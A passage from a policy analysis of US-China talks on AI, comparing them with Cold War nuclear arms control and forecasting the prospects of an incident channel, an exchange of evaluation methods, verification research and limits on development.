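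AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Five years passed between the experts' meeting in Geneva and the test ban. If AI keeps improving at the rate METR reported in November 2026, the length of task it can complete will grow about a hundredfold during a two-year negotiation. Any technical threshold negotiators set at the start would probably be useless by the end. Regular meetings, like the yearly naval reviews under the Incidents at Sea agreement, suit AI better than a detailed treaty because the participants can keep changing the definitions. Rivals may also lose less by sharing some secrets, since a testing technique that gives one side an advantage in January may be common knowledge by December.

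### What to expect from the current talks

The incident channel has the best prospects. It requires each side to disclose little, both leaders have agreed to it, and it needs no vote in Congress. By the end of 2027 the two governments will probably have named offices to run it and agreed on at least a rough definition of an incident. They will probably use it less than they should, and mostly for accidents that the other side would notice anyway, as seems to have happened with the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Xinhua reports that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and including the channel in that plan would be a good early sign. If the channel failed while trade relations stayed calm, that would suggest low disclosure and leaders' support matter much less than the historical cases indicate.

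An exchange of evaluation methods is less certain. Bessent expects one, but according to EconoTimes, China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention it. The most likely result is an exchange of general practices that leaves out tests for hacking and weapons skills. This work is also the most vulnerable to a repeat of 1999. American agencies already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, so a member of Congress could easily describe a meeting about testing as helping the copiers, whatever the participants discussed. It would be sensible to record what each side disclosed, as the American laboratories did in the 1990s, but that might not be enough.

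Joint work on verification will probably stay with academics and unofficial dialogues for now. Governments have little reason to pay for tools to check an agreement they are not negotiating. But they would be wise to start early, because the tools take years to develop. The United States began funding research on detecting underground nuclear tests long before any treaty banned them, and did so without Soviet help. Each country could likewise fund research on AI verification on its own.

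Limits on development are unlikely while relations and beliefs stay as they are. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the US-China dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI down. Officials may be more flexible than the president's speeches suggest, since Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials were discussing safeguards while Trump rejected them in public. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is the most promising kind of limit, because each government could impose these requirements on its own companies and publish the rules without revealing anything about its models. The requirements would still slow companies down, so each government would want to know that the other was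 enforcing its rules.

A serious accident that visibly hurt people in both countries could change these odds quickly, as fallout did for nuclear testing. If the two countries agreed to cap training or pause together before the end of 2027 without such an accident, that would be strong evidence that the old cases are a poor guide to AI.
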